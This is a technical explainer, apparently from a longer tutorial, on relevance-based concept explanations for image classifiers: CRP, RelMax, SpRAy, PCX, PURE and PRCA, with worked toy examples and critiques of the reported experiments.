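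The maps depend on which LRP rule is used. In most convolutional layers, Achtibat and colleagues use a rule that passes relevance only along positive contributions. In the example, this rule would assign all 3 of the eye channel's points to the eye pixel. The channel's total would stay the same, but its map would no longer show that the back pixel lowered the channel's activation.

The maps of a layer's channels add up to the ordinary heatmap only if all the relevance passes through that layer. In a ResNet, shortcut connections carry some of the relevance around a layer. Most layers of a ResNet-34 received less than 7% of the total relevance, so the channels in any one of these layers account for little of the prediction.

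CRP changes only the backward pass, so the activations stay the same. A channel's map therefore shows that channel's share of the score, not what the network would have output without it.

### Ranking a layer's channels for one image

CRP ranks channels by adding up each one's relevance over all its positions. A single backward pass gives the totals for every channel, and each heatmap takes another pass. For a northern flicker, a woodpecker with spotted plumage, the top channels in one layer of a ResNet-34 responded to dots, a red spot, black eyes and stripes. In this ranking, the dotted texture contributed most, although the ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the bird's head.

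The sum can also cover only part of the image. For a white stork, the three most relevant channels at the beak all responded to red or orange, while those at the wing responded to parallel lines, fine lines and a woolly texture.

A person may need to look at only a small share of a layer's channels to find most of what a prediction depends on. Achtibat and colleagues examined 250 confident predictions in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, which has 512 channels. On average, the 58 most relevant channels accounted for 85% of the positive relevance, and the top 100 for 95%. They then set channels to zero, starting with the most relevant. Removing 14 channels reduced the class output by 85%, and removing 20 reduced it by 95%. When they started with the least relevant, they had to remove 508 channels to get the same 85% drop.

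The ranking separates channels that matter to the output from channels that don't. But the 14 channels hold far less than 85% of the relevance, so a channel's share doesn't predict how much the output will fall without it.

### Breaking a channel down into lower-layer channels

The same procedure can stop at a lower hidden layer instead of continuing to the pixels. In the toy basketball network from the first section, neuron A has a relevance of 8 and passes 4 to the grass channel and 4 to the ball channel. Grass therefore accounts for half of A's relevance. Neuron B passes −4 to grass, however, so the channel's total relevance to the prediction is zero.

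In a convolutional network, the relevance that channel $j$ passes to a lower channel $i$ is the sum over all pairs of positions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_{u,v} \sum_{p,q} R_{(u,v,i) \leftarrow (p,q,j)}$$

The positions $(p,q)$ belong to the upper layer and $(u,v)$ to the lower one. Sorting the lower channels by this quantity shows which of them the upper channel depended on for this image.

Achtibat and colleagues apply this to a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird. They start from a relevant channel in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, which they call "animal on branch" because it tends to be relevant for images of animals on branches. At each step down, they keep the two most relevant channels. Some of these channels respond to horizontal wood and to brown, knobby surfaces, while others respond to colourful feathers and threads, so the upper channel combines evidence from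 the branch and the plumage. The result is a concept composition graph, in which the width of each connection shows how much relevance flows along it.

In another example, a channel called "animal in dry grassland" contributes to the prediction "leopard". It draws mostly on channels for trees, grass and straw, and partly on one for dotted textures. Much of its evidence for this image therefore comes from the vegetation, although its name alone could suggest that it detects the animal.

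Each of these graphs describes a single prediction, and a different image could activate the same channel through different lower channels. Deeper graphs also take more computation, because a single backward pass merges all the paths that lead to a channel two layers down. To separate the paths, CRP must run an additional pass for each intermediate channel, conditioned on both that channel and the original one.

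### Choosing images that show what a channel means

A channel is identified only by a number. To find out what it represents, researchers usually use Activation Maximization (ActMax), which looks for the images that activate the channel most. Some versions generate these images, while others pick them from a dataset. Those that use a dataset score each image by the sum of the channel's activations over all positions, or by the highest single activation, and show the top few images.

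Achtibat and colleagues propose Relevance Maximization (RelMax), which replaces activation with relevance in these scores:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{sum}}^{\text{rel}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \theta) \qquad \mathcal{T}_{\text{max}}^{\text{rel}}(x) = \max_i R_i(x \mid \theta)$$

The index $i$ runs over the channel's neurons, and $\theta$ specifies the class, normally the correct one for each image. The method then crops the images to the neuron's receptive field and blacks out the pixels with low relevance to the channel.

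Why would the strongest activation not be useful to the prediction? The paper illustrates this with two channels that feed a single ReLU neuron:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b), \quad w_1 > 0, \; w_2 < 0$$

Take $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -1$ and $b = 0$, and let the relevance of the ReLU neuron equal its output. Two images give these values:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output $y$ | Relevance of $x_1$ |
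| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image P | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Image Q | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

ActMax picks image P to illustrate channel 1, because the channel's activation is 6 in P and 4 in Q. But channel 2 cancels channel 1 in image P, so the ReLU outputs zero and nothing reaches the later layers. RelMax picks image Q, where channel 1 makes the neuron fire.

In a real network, a channel feeds many neurons, so a signal that one of them blocks may still get through another. How far activation and relevance diverge therefore has to be measured. For one strongly activating neuron in an intermediate ResNet layer, Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of 0.547 between activation and relevance across images, which means a straight-line fit would explain about 30% of the variation. When they averaged the activation and relevance of each neuron in a channel over many images, the correlation across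 neurons was only 0.111. Both figures come from a single layer, so they don't show how far activation and relevance diverge in general.

Across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the sets of top images that ActMax and RelMax selected for a channel overlapped on average by less than 0.3, where 1 would mean identical sets.

For one VGG16 channel, ActMax selects images of brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but the channel is most relevant to the classes alligator, limousine and crocodile. The network apparently uses the channel's response to coarse patterns to recognise scales rather than fruit. In the top RelMax image, an alligator, the channel is the second most relevant in its layer and holds 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. In the top ActMax image, an ambulance, it ranks 27th with 0.8%.

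In the first layer of a network, the weights apply directly to colours, so we can compare them with the example images. Two channels of a ResNet-34 trained on birds both activate strongly on green, and ActMax shows green images for both. RelMax shows yellow images for one of them, which fits that channel's weights. They favour green and suppress blue, so the channel also responds strongly to yellow, which combines red and green. The other channel's weights suppress red, so yellow barely activates it.

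RelMax is also less sensitive than ActMax to whether it uses the sum or the maximum. For a channel that is most relevant to bow ties, both versions of RelMax show ties. ActMax shows ties with the maximum, but rounded shapes and orange objects with the sum. This stability is useful because nobody knows in advance whether a channel's pattern is small or covers the whole image. It doesn't prove that the RelMax images are correct, since both versions could be misleading in the same way.

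RelMax favors images the network classifies with high confidence, because relevance starts from the class score. When Achtibat and colleagues add images from another dataset, they suggest dividing relevance by the layer's total absolute relevance, since the added images would otherwise rarely rank near the top. RelMax can also miss patterns that activate a channel but seldom matter in the dataset. Such a pattern could still affect the prediction for an unusual new image, which is a good reason to look at both sets, as Achtibat and colleagues recommend.

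Because relevance depends on the class, RelMax can show how different classes use the same channel. For example, one channel is most relevant for strawberries, ambulances and hens. The images for these classes show red berries, red stripes and red combs respectively, which makes it easier to see that they share the colour red.

### Do the explanations help people?

Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP and RelMax on 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks. Participants had to decide whether a black border around an image had influenced the prediction.

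One experiment used two VGG16 networks fine-tuned on ImageNet. In the first network's training data, only images from 30 randomly chosen classes had a border, so the network could learn to use it as a shortcut. In the second network's data, every image had the border, so it carried no information about the class. The experiment included only cases where cropping out the border lowered the class score by at least 20% in the first network (31% on average) but changed it by less than 2% in the second.

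Participants were in five groups of 25, and each person saw 14 explanations from a single method, seven per network. Four groups saw heatmaps from LRP, Integrated Gradients, SHAP or Grad-CAM. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and Grad-CAM combines a late layer's activation maps, weighted by their average gradients. The fifth group saw heatmaps and RelMax images for the four most relevant channels according to CRP.

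| Method | Correct answers | Confidence | Perceived clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP with RelMax | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

Guessing would give 50%, so Integrated Gradients barely helped, although its users were the most confident. CRP did much better than every other method, and all the differences were statistically significant. CRP's users recognised 89% of the cases where the border mattered, but they also thought it mattered in 27% of the cases where it didn't. They rated its explanations the least clear, which the authors attribute to the amount of information.

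The study doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from relevance, because only the CRP group saw example images and short text labels for the concepts. A captioning model generated draft labels, and the authors edited them where necessary. A label that mentions a border would give away much of the answer. A fairer test of relevance would show another group the same kind of display, with the channels and images chosen by activation. The authors also write that they chose the group size so that the differences would become significant. If they did so after looking at results, the reported p-values are too low, although a lead of 17 percentage points over Grad-CAM is large.

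### Relations between concepts, and tasks beyond classification

*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) presents CoReX, a method that describes how concepts are arranged in the image, which a ranked list of channels leaves out. A teapot and a vase might both have parts that look like a handle or a spout, but a spout to the right of a handle suggests a teapot. CoReX uses CRP to find relevant concepts in the last convolutional layer and locate them in the images. It then uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, to find combinations of concepts and spatial relations that separate one class from a similar one. The rule about the spout covers only teapots that face right, so a class may need several rules. Finzel and colleagues report that the rules reproduce the classifier's decisions faithfully, and that combined visual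 and verbal explanations helped experts assess its performance more than either kind alone. But the rules form a separate model that imitates the classifier's outputs, so even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the classifier itself uses the relation "right of".

CRP needs a score to start from, but a segmentation network outputs class scores for every pixel and an object detector outputs them for many boxes. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues start from the scores of all pixels assigned to the chosen class, or from the class score of one box, and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. To compare ways of ranking channels, they set channels to zero in rank order in four networks and scored how strongly the output fell (higher is better). Ranking by LRP-ε scored 4.54 for a UNet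 segmentation network and 1.42 for the YOLOv6 detector, against 2.83 and 0.82 for ranking by activation. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM also beat activation in all four networks, and Grad-CAM beat LRP-ε in one of them, so the main benefit seems to come from taking the output into account rather than from LRP specifically. Activation is a particularly poor guide when an image contains several objects, because it doesn't indicate which object's detection a channel contributed to. Dreyer and colleagues also measured how much of each channel's positive relevance lay outside the object. YOLOv6 used dog channels to detect frisbees, and when they painted the dog out of one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. However, setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee score by only about 6%, so those channels don't fully explain the missed detection.

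### When a channel is not one concept

All of these results depend on the assumption that each channel represents one concept, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge does not hold in general. When several channels share a pattern, the ranking can fill with near-duplicates, or one important concept can be spread across several channels that each look minor. Some channels are also hard to interpret. In a koala example, four of the five most relevant channels highlight the animal's face, but neither their heatmaps nor their RelMax images make clear what they detect there.

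Achtibat and colleagues find related channels by comparing their activation maps. For channels $q$ and $p$, they take 40 images that illustrate $q$ and compute the cosine similarity between the two channels' maps on each image. They average the results, repeat the calculation with the images for $p$, and take the mean of the two averages. The similarity is 1 if the two maps are always proportional and 0 if the channels never activate at the same positions. A two-dimensional plot of the similarities shows clusters of related channels.

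One cluster in a VGG16 contains four channels that respond to buttons and keys. All four activate on both laptops and remote controls, so it would be natural to merge them into a single "button" concept. Their relevance shows why this would be a mistake:

| Channel's typical pattern | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round buttons (two channels) | Positive | Negative |
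| Keyboard layout | Negative | Positive |
| Mixture of round and angular buttons | None | Weakly negative or none |

The network uses the differences between these channels to tell the two classes apart. If the round-button channels added 3 points to the "remote control" score and the keyboard channel subtracted 2, a merged concept would show only 1 point and hide the evidence against the class. The mixed channel matters mainly for a third class, typewriter keyboards. Similar activations can therefore show that channels respond to the same subject, but not that they affect predictions in the same way.

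CRP can compute a heatmap and a total relevance for a group of channels by keeping all of them in the masking step. But grouping can't separate the patterns within a polysemantic channel, such as the VGG16 channel that responds to both cars and reptile scales. For that channel, RelMax returns limousines and alligators in the same set of examples. Choosing a class can separate these examples, unless the network uses both patterns for that class.

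## What changes when relevance is clustered instead of activations?

To read concepts from a polysemantic neuron, such as the VGG16 channel that responds to both cars and reptile scales, we first have to split it. A natural first step is to group the images that activate it most. The groups depend on whether we call two images similar when they produce similar activations or when the neuron fires for similar reasons. The same choice comes up when grouping a classifier's predictions.

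### Splitting a neuron by activations

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, use activations. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the 100 images that activate the neuron most. For each one, average every channel of the neuron's layer over all positions, which gives one vector per image.
2. Merge the closest vectors step by step until the remaining clusters are further apart than a chosen threshold. This sets the number of clusters.
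3. Run k-means with that number, then drop outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images.
4. Average the vectors in each cluster and scale the result to length 1. This is the cluster's concept vector.

Neuron 35 in a late layer of Inception-V3 responds to apples and to sports scenes, and the method returns a separate direction for each. The threshold controls how specific the concepts are. For a neuron that responds to underwater scenes, a low threshold separates scuba divers from coral and a high one merges them.

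In a test, eight people always found the one image that didn't belong with four others, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. The concepts were clearly readable, but the test included no competing method.

A concept vector contains everything the images in its cluster share, including features that don't affect the neuron. If most apple photographs also show leaves, the apple vector will include channels for leaves, even if leaves have no effect on neuron 35.

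### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that each pattern reaches a polysemantic neuron by its own route, through different neurons in the layer below. For each of the 100 most activating images, they compute how much every lower neuron $i$ contributed to the activation of neuron $k$:

$$R_i = A_i \, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

PURE computes relevance vectors as gradient times input, with the neuron's own activation in place of the class score. K-means then clusters these vectors, and each cluster centre defines a "virtual" neuron. To find which virtual neuron is active in a new image, PURE computes the image's relevance vector and picks the nearest centre.

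Suppose the layer below has three channels, which respond to bright line segments, knobbly texture and tables. A neuron adds the first two and gives the third zero weight.

| Image | Activations below | Neuron's activation | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock on a table | (4, 0, 9) | 4 | (4, 0, 0) |
| Cauliflower on a table | (0, 4, 9) | 4 | (0, 4, 0) |
| Clock on a wall | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | (4, 0, 0) |

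The two table images have fairly similar activations, at a distance of 5.7, while the two clock images are 9 apart. K-means on the activations therefore puts the clock and the cauliflower together because of the table. The relevance vectors of the two clocks are identical, so k-means on relevance separates clocks from cauliflower. (O'Mahony and colleagues cluster activations in the neuron's own layer, but a table can affect other neurons there in the same way.)

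In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) describe a channel in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, channel 1660, that activates strongly on both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The average relevance vectors for the two classes have a cosine similarity of 0.47, so the channel uses partly different inputs for each.

Clustering relevance can also fail to separate concepts. If a single lower channel responded to both line segments and knobbly texture, the clock and the cauliflower would get the same relevance vector, and PURE would find only one concept. PURE's relevance also explains the neuron's activation rather than the class prediction, so a virtual neuron that responds only to clocks may still contribute nothing to any prediction.

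### How PURE compares with activation clustering

Dreyer and colleagues tested both approaches on the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, all trained on ImageNet. They cropped each image to the part relevant to the neuron and used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to measure how similar the crops look. In a good clustering, CLIP distances are small between crops in the same cluster and large between crops in different clusters.

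PURE separated the crops better than activation clustering in all three networks, for any number of clusters from two to five. In ResNet-101, it did nearly as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. The paper plots the improvement over activation clustering and calls it significant, but doesn't give its size in the text.

Clustering relevance may work better than clustering activations because relevance is less affected by other objects in the image. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon. The activations for its top images also vary with whether the image contains an airplane or a boat, but the relevance vectors mostly don't.

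I see two problems with the comparison. PURE uses relevance instead of activations but also looks one layer lower, so part of its lead could come from the choice of layer. CLIP is also an imperfect measure. One neuron apparently responds to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, so a method that correctly kept them together would score worse. Dreyer and colleagues point this out and ask whether a method should separate what looks different or what the model treats as different.

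Both methods can also fail when many of the top images come from one class, because those images are so close together that they form one cluster and everything else ends up in the other. Many neurons also may not need splitting. Dividing each neuron's crops into two groups by CLIP similarity produced a large improvement for only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50 layer.

### From virtual neurons to real ones

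A virtual neuron is a label for an image, not a part of the network, so it doesn't provide a way to switch off only channel 1660's response to clocks. Hesse and colleagues make this possible by copying the channel. They remove the connections used mainly for cauliflowers from one copy and those used mainly for clocks from another. Adding the two copies would count their shared connections twice, so they subtract a third copy containing only those connections to restore the original activation.

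Across all the polysemantic channels found in that layer, the first new channel had 114% of the original activation on images of its own class and −9% on images of the other class. For the second, the figures were 125% and −21%. But the method needs class labels and handles only two concepts at a time.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron into subunits without using labels. It multiplies each lower activation by its weight to get its exact contribution to the neuron, clusters these contributions, and divides the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits, one for each cluster. In the example above, one subunit would get the weight for line segments and the other the weight for knobbly texture. Subunits share any weight that doesn't clearly belong to one of them. They always add up to the original neuron's value before its nonlinearity, so the network's output stays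 the same.

In DINOv2, the subunits were much easier to describe than the original neurons. When Bağcı and colleagues predicted a unit's activation from a single concept, the average correlation with the actual activation was 0.34 for subunits and 0.10 for neurons. Splitting the weights at random did far worse than DUNE, so the gain doesn't come merely from having more units.

Clustering raw activations instead gave mixed results. Each unit's top images were more alike in the network's feature space, as expected, since the units were cluster centres in that space. But vision-language models rated DUNE's units as more coherent, and single concepts predicted the activations of DUNE's units much better. The activation versions also differed from DUNE in how their units were built, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of relevance either.

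### Clustering the heatmaps of whole predictions

A classifier can reach the same prediction in several ways, and relevance can be used to sort predictions just as it sorts the images that excite a neuron. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) for this purpose:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
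2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link similar heatmaps in a network and divide it with spectral clustering.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, a list of numbers that describes how the network divides.

Each completely separate group of heatmaps adds one eigenvalue of zero, and each nearly separate group adds one close to zero. If the eigenvalues, in ascending order, start 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.6, the jump after the third value suggests three clusters. A person then inspects the clusters to see what the classifier was using.

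SpRAy grouped the heatmaps for horse images from an older, non-neural type of classifier into four clusters. In one cluster, the heatmaps focused on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding scenery. The remaining two focused on a source tag, a line of text that appears on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

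Lapuschkin and colleagues found with SpRAy that a neural network used the padding around aeroplane images, usually plain blue, as evidence for "aeroplane". They had missed this when they inspected heatmaps by hand. Clustering the raw images could also have grouped pictures with blue borders, but it wouldn't have shown that the classifier used the borders.

Later work kept the procedure and made it easier to apply at scale. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) suggests ranking classes by eigenvalue gap so that people know which classes to inspect first. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans, clustering both the scans and their heatmaps.

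SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the relevance is, not by which concept it belongs to. The source tag probably formed two clusters because it sits at different positions in portrait and landscape photographs, although the classifier used it in the same way. SpRAy might also group different concepts together. In the age-estimation example from the first section, it might put predictions based on large irises in the same cluster as predictions based on heavy wrinkles, because both features are around the eyes. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes, SpRAy can also use CRP's channel-specific heatmaps.

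### Typical predictions as mixtures of concepts

In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) treat each channel as a concept and sum its relevance over all positions, as CRP does. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), therefore discards the positions and represents each prediction as a vector $\nu$ with one relevance value per channel.

For each class $k$, PCX fits a Gaussian mixture model to the vectors of the training images:

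$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k \, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

Each component $i$ is a group of similar predictions. Its centre $\mu_i^k$ is called a prototype, $\Sigma_i^k$ describes how the vectors spread around it, and $\lambda_i^k$ is its share of the class. The user chooses the number of components. Because a prototype is an average, not an image, PCX illustrates it with the nearest training image.

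A new prediction is an outlier if $\log p^k(\nu)$ is low. The difference $\nu - \mu_i^k$ shows which concepts are unusual. Suppose a flamingo prototype has relevance 6 for red and 2 for water, and a new prediction has 4 for each. Red is 2 below the prototype and water is 2 above it. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for red and 2 for water, red is four standard deviations from the prototype and water is one. The mixture model accounts for these standard deviations, while Euclidean distance would treat both differences as equal.

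### Does relevance make better prototypes?

Dreyer and colleagues repeated the procedure with activation vectors in place of relevance vectors. These are their results for a ResNet-18, averaged over layers (higher is better):

| Measure | LRP-ε | LRP, mixed rules | Mean activation | Maximum activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | 14.2 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Stability | 90.6 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
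| Sparseness | 36.6 | 22.8 | 12.2 | 4.9 |
| Coverage | 66.5 | 56.5 | 41.6 | 39.5 |
| Outlier detection | 78.8 | 73.3 | 60.8 | 57.7 |

Faithfulness measures how far the class score falls when the prototype's top channels are set to zero. Stability is the similarity between prototypes from different subsets of the data, and sparseness is higher when a few channels dominate. Coverage tests how accurately the method assigns images to one of eight related classes, such as eight kinds of cat (chance is 12.5%). Outlier detection tests how accurately it recognises images from other classes in the same family (chance is 50%).

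Clustering relevance gives clearly better coverage and outlier detection than clustering activations, including on VGG16 and EfficientNet. It improves faithfulness by much less. Activation prototypes are more stable than those from LRP-ε, but a prototype can be stable simply because it looks much the same for every image.

However, the coverage test may favour relevance. A relevance vector depends on which class score it explains. If the last layer has activations (2, 2), and the weights are (3, 0) for "lynx" and (0, 3) for "leopard", the relevance vector is (6, 0) for "lynx" and (0, 6) for "leopard". Explaining the predicted class therefore puts information about that class directly into the vector. Activation vectors don't have this advantage, so I would not read the whole 25-point gap as evidence of better concepts.

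The attribution method matters more than the clustering algorithm. Replacing LRP-ε with the mixed LRP rules lowered ResNet-18's coverage by 10 points, while replacing the mixture model with k-means lowered it by less than 4.

A separate test used images from unrelated datasets, which a safe classifier should flag. For networks trained on birds, PCX scored 98.0 on average out of 100, while an older method that fits Gaussians to activations scored 80.8. Most of that gap comes from LSUN, a dataset of scenes. Without it, the averages are about 97 and 92. For networks trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, a method based on the output scores did slightly better than PCX.

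A relevance vector can also miss unfamiliar content. If the classifier doesn't use a strange object in its prediction, the object may barely change the relevance vector, and PCX will then treat the prediction as typical. Activations could reveal the object, but they wouldn't show whether it affected the prediction.

A typical prediction isn't necessarily sound, either. In the "carton" class, the prototype's most characteristic concept was a Chinese watermark that appears on many of the training images. PCX would classify a new carton image with the watermark as typical. The prototypes are useful here because a person can inspect a few of them instead of thousands of predictions. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends the same approach to networks that outline floods and detect cars.

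### Grouping neurons and linking the groups

PCX describes predictions at one layer at a time. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, combine activation clusters with relevance to follow a class through several layers. Their method starts from the class's output neuron and works downwards:

1. For each neuron, find the 50 image patches that activate it most.
2. Select the 16 neurons in the layer below that matter most to it. Ideally, these are the neurons whose removal would change the 50 patches most, but there are far too many possible sets to test. NeurFlow therefore ranks neurons by Integrated Gradients, applied to the upper neuron's activation.
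3. Cluster each neuron's patches by their activations, so that a polysemantic neuron gets several sets of patches.
4. Group neurons that have similar sets of patches. One neuron can belong to several groups.
5. Link the groups in adjacent layers by influence.

The weight of one neuron's influence on another is the first neuron's importance divided by the sum of the absolute importances of all the selected neurons. For example, importances of 6, −3 and 1 give weights of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. The link between two groups is the sum of the weights between their members. The method groups neurons by their activations and uses relevance to choose which neurons to include and how strongly to link them.

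In ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, masking the selected neurons reduced accuracy far more than masking the same number of random ones. In one GoogLeNet layer, masking them reduced accuracy on the tested classes almost to zero. These results support the selection step, although random neurons are a weak baseline, and the test doesn't show whether the grouping helps.

Cao and colleagues also examined images that ResNet-50 had wrongly labelled "bee". Most of them strongly activated groups for pink petals and green backgrounds, and masking those groups changed the predictions. Masking a polysemantic neuron removes all its patterns at once, so the petals may not explain the whole effect. But the images whose "bee" score fell most showed the expected petals or greenery, which supports the interpretation of the groups.

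The grouping step has the same weakness as merging the button channels in the previous section. If two neurons in a group have weights of 0.6 and −0.6, the weights cancel and the group's link is 0.

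## How can a whole subspace be chosen for its contribution to the prediction?

Grouping channels leaves the patterns inside each channel mixed. Chormai and colleagues therefore use relevance to find subspaces, which can combine any channels in any proportions.

PRCA (principal relevant component analysis) finds a single subspace that carries as much of the class score as possible, while DRSA (disentangled relevant subspace analysis) divides the whole layer into several subspaces, ideally one for each concept. Both methods need a formula for the relevance of an arbitrary subspace, but LRP assigns relevance only to neurons.

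### Giving each subspace its own neurons

The solution is to insert an extra layer, which Chormai and colleagues call a virtual layer, after the hidden layer of interest. It rotates each feature vector $a$ into new coordinates and then rotates it back:

$$h_k = U_k^\top a, \qquad a' = \sum_{k=1}^{K} U_k h_k = a$$

The columns of the matrix $U_k$ span subspace $k$. All the columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, both within and between subspaces. The vector $h_k$ contains the coordinates of $a$ inside subspace $k$. Together the subspaces fill the whole space, so the parts add up to $a$ exactly and the classifier's output stays the same.

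In the toy basketball network from the first section, the grass channel has activation 2 and the ball channel has activation 1, so $a = (2, 1)$. Suppose the two subspaces are the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The coordinates of $a$ along them are then 2.2 and −0.4, and rotating back gives 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) − 0.4 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1).

The coordinates $h_k$ now act as neurons, so LRP can pass relevance down to them. The basic rule splits the relevance $R_j$ of each channel in proportion to what each subspace contributed to that channel:

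$$R_k = \sum_j \frac{(U_k h_k)_j}{a'_j} \, R_j$$

The ratio $c_j = R_j / a'_j$ doesn't depend on the subspaces. It is the relevance that channel $j$ receives per unit of activation, and the list of these ratios is the context vector $c$. Substituting it into the rule gives

$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

The relevance of a subspace is therefore the dot product of the activation and the context vector after we project both onto the subspace.

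In the toy network, grass has relevance 0 and ball has relevance 5, so the context vector is (0/2, 5/1) = (0, 5). Its coordinates along the two directions are 3 and 4. The first direction has relevance 2.2 × 3 = 6.6, and the second has −0.4 × 4 = −1.6. The two relevances add up to 5, the network's score, although neither direction corresponds to a channel.

The sum comes out right for any set of orthogonal subspaces that fills the space:

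$$\sum_k R_k = a^\top \Big(\sum_k U_k U_k^\top\Big) c = a^\top c = \sum_j R_j$$

The matrices $U_k U_k^\top$ add up to the identity matrix, which drops out. The formula shows that, unlike in MCD, a subspace's relevance doesn't depend on how the method divides the rest of the space.

### Where the attribution method comes in

The attribution method affects the result only through the context vector $c$. With gradient times input, $c$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. With Integrated Gradients and a reference of zero, $c$ is the average of this gradient along the path.

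Shapley values don't fit the formula exactly, because the value of a group of rotated coordinates is not a simple dot product. Chormai and colleagues approximate them by computing a Shapley value for each channel and then using the LRP rule to go from channels to subspaces. In the toy network, the Shapley values are 0.5 for grass and 4.5 for ball, which gives the context vector (0.25, 4.5) instead of (0, 5). A search based on Shapley values would therefore treat grass as slightly useful.

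Once a subspace has a relevance score, the attribution method can continue to the pixels through that subspace alone, as CRP does for a single channel. In a convolutional network, the same rotation applies at every image position. Each subspace gets its own heatmap, so four subspaces take about four times as much computation as an ordinary heatmap. With LRP, these heatmaps add up to the ordinary one at every pixel. With Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, only the totals over all pixels add up, because Chormai and colleagues hold the context vector fixed to avoid a nested calculation that would take much more computation.

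### PRCA: the most relevant subspace

PRCA looks for the subspace with the highest average relevance over a set of images, usually the training images of one class:

$$\max_U \; \mathbb{E}\left[(U^\top a)^\top (U^\top c)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^\top U = I$$

The constraint keeps the directions orthogonal and of length 1. Without it, we could raise the relevance without limit by making the directions longer.

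For a single direction $u$, the average relevance is $u^\top \mathbb{E}[a c^\top]\, u$. Transposing the matrix in the middle doesn't change this number, so we can replace the matrix with the average of itself and its transpose:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^\top \Sigma \, u, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[a c^\top + c a^\top\right]$$

Because the matrix $\Sigma$ is symmetric, the direction with the highest average relevance is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and its average relevance is half that eigenvalue. For a subspace with $d$ dimensions, PRCA takes the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A standard eigenvalue solver finds them in one step, without training.

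If the context and activation vectors are equal, $\Sigma$ equals $2\,\mathbb{E}[a a^\top]$ and PRCA becomes uncentred PCA, which is PCA without subtracting the mean. PCA on activations therefore gives the most relevant directions only if the network responds to each channel in proportion to its activation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that much of the information of interest depends on context, so variance alone cannot capture it. PRCA helps because each image has its own context vector, but its directions are still orthogonal, like PCA's.

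### When PRCA mixes in a channel that the output ignores

Suppose a layer has a grass channel and a ball channel, and the output is the activation of the ball channel. The context vector is then $c = (0, 1)$ for every image.

Take two images with activations (4, 1) and (−4, 1), which both have an output of 1. Grass varies far more than ball, and the matrix that PCA uses is

$$\mathbb{E}[a a^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

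PCA picks the grass axis, which has no effect on the output. For PRCA, the positive and negative grass activations cancel in the average:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

PRCA picks the ball axis, with an average relevance of 1. This is the whole output, and the grass axis has relevance 0.

Now change the activations to (4, 1) and (2, 1). The output is still 1 for both images, and it still ignores grass. But the average grass activation is now 3 instead of 0, so

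$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are $1 \pm \sqrt{10}$, or about 4.16 and −2.16. PRCA picks the direction (0.585, 0.811), a mixture of ball and grass with an average relevance of 2.08. The remaining direction, (0.811, −0.585), has an average relevance of −1.08. The two add up to the whole output's relevance of 1, as conservation requires, but the direction PRCA picks has more than twice that relevance.

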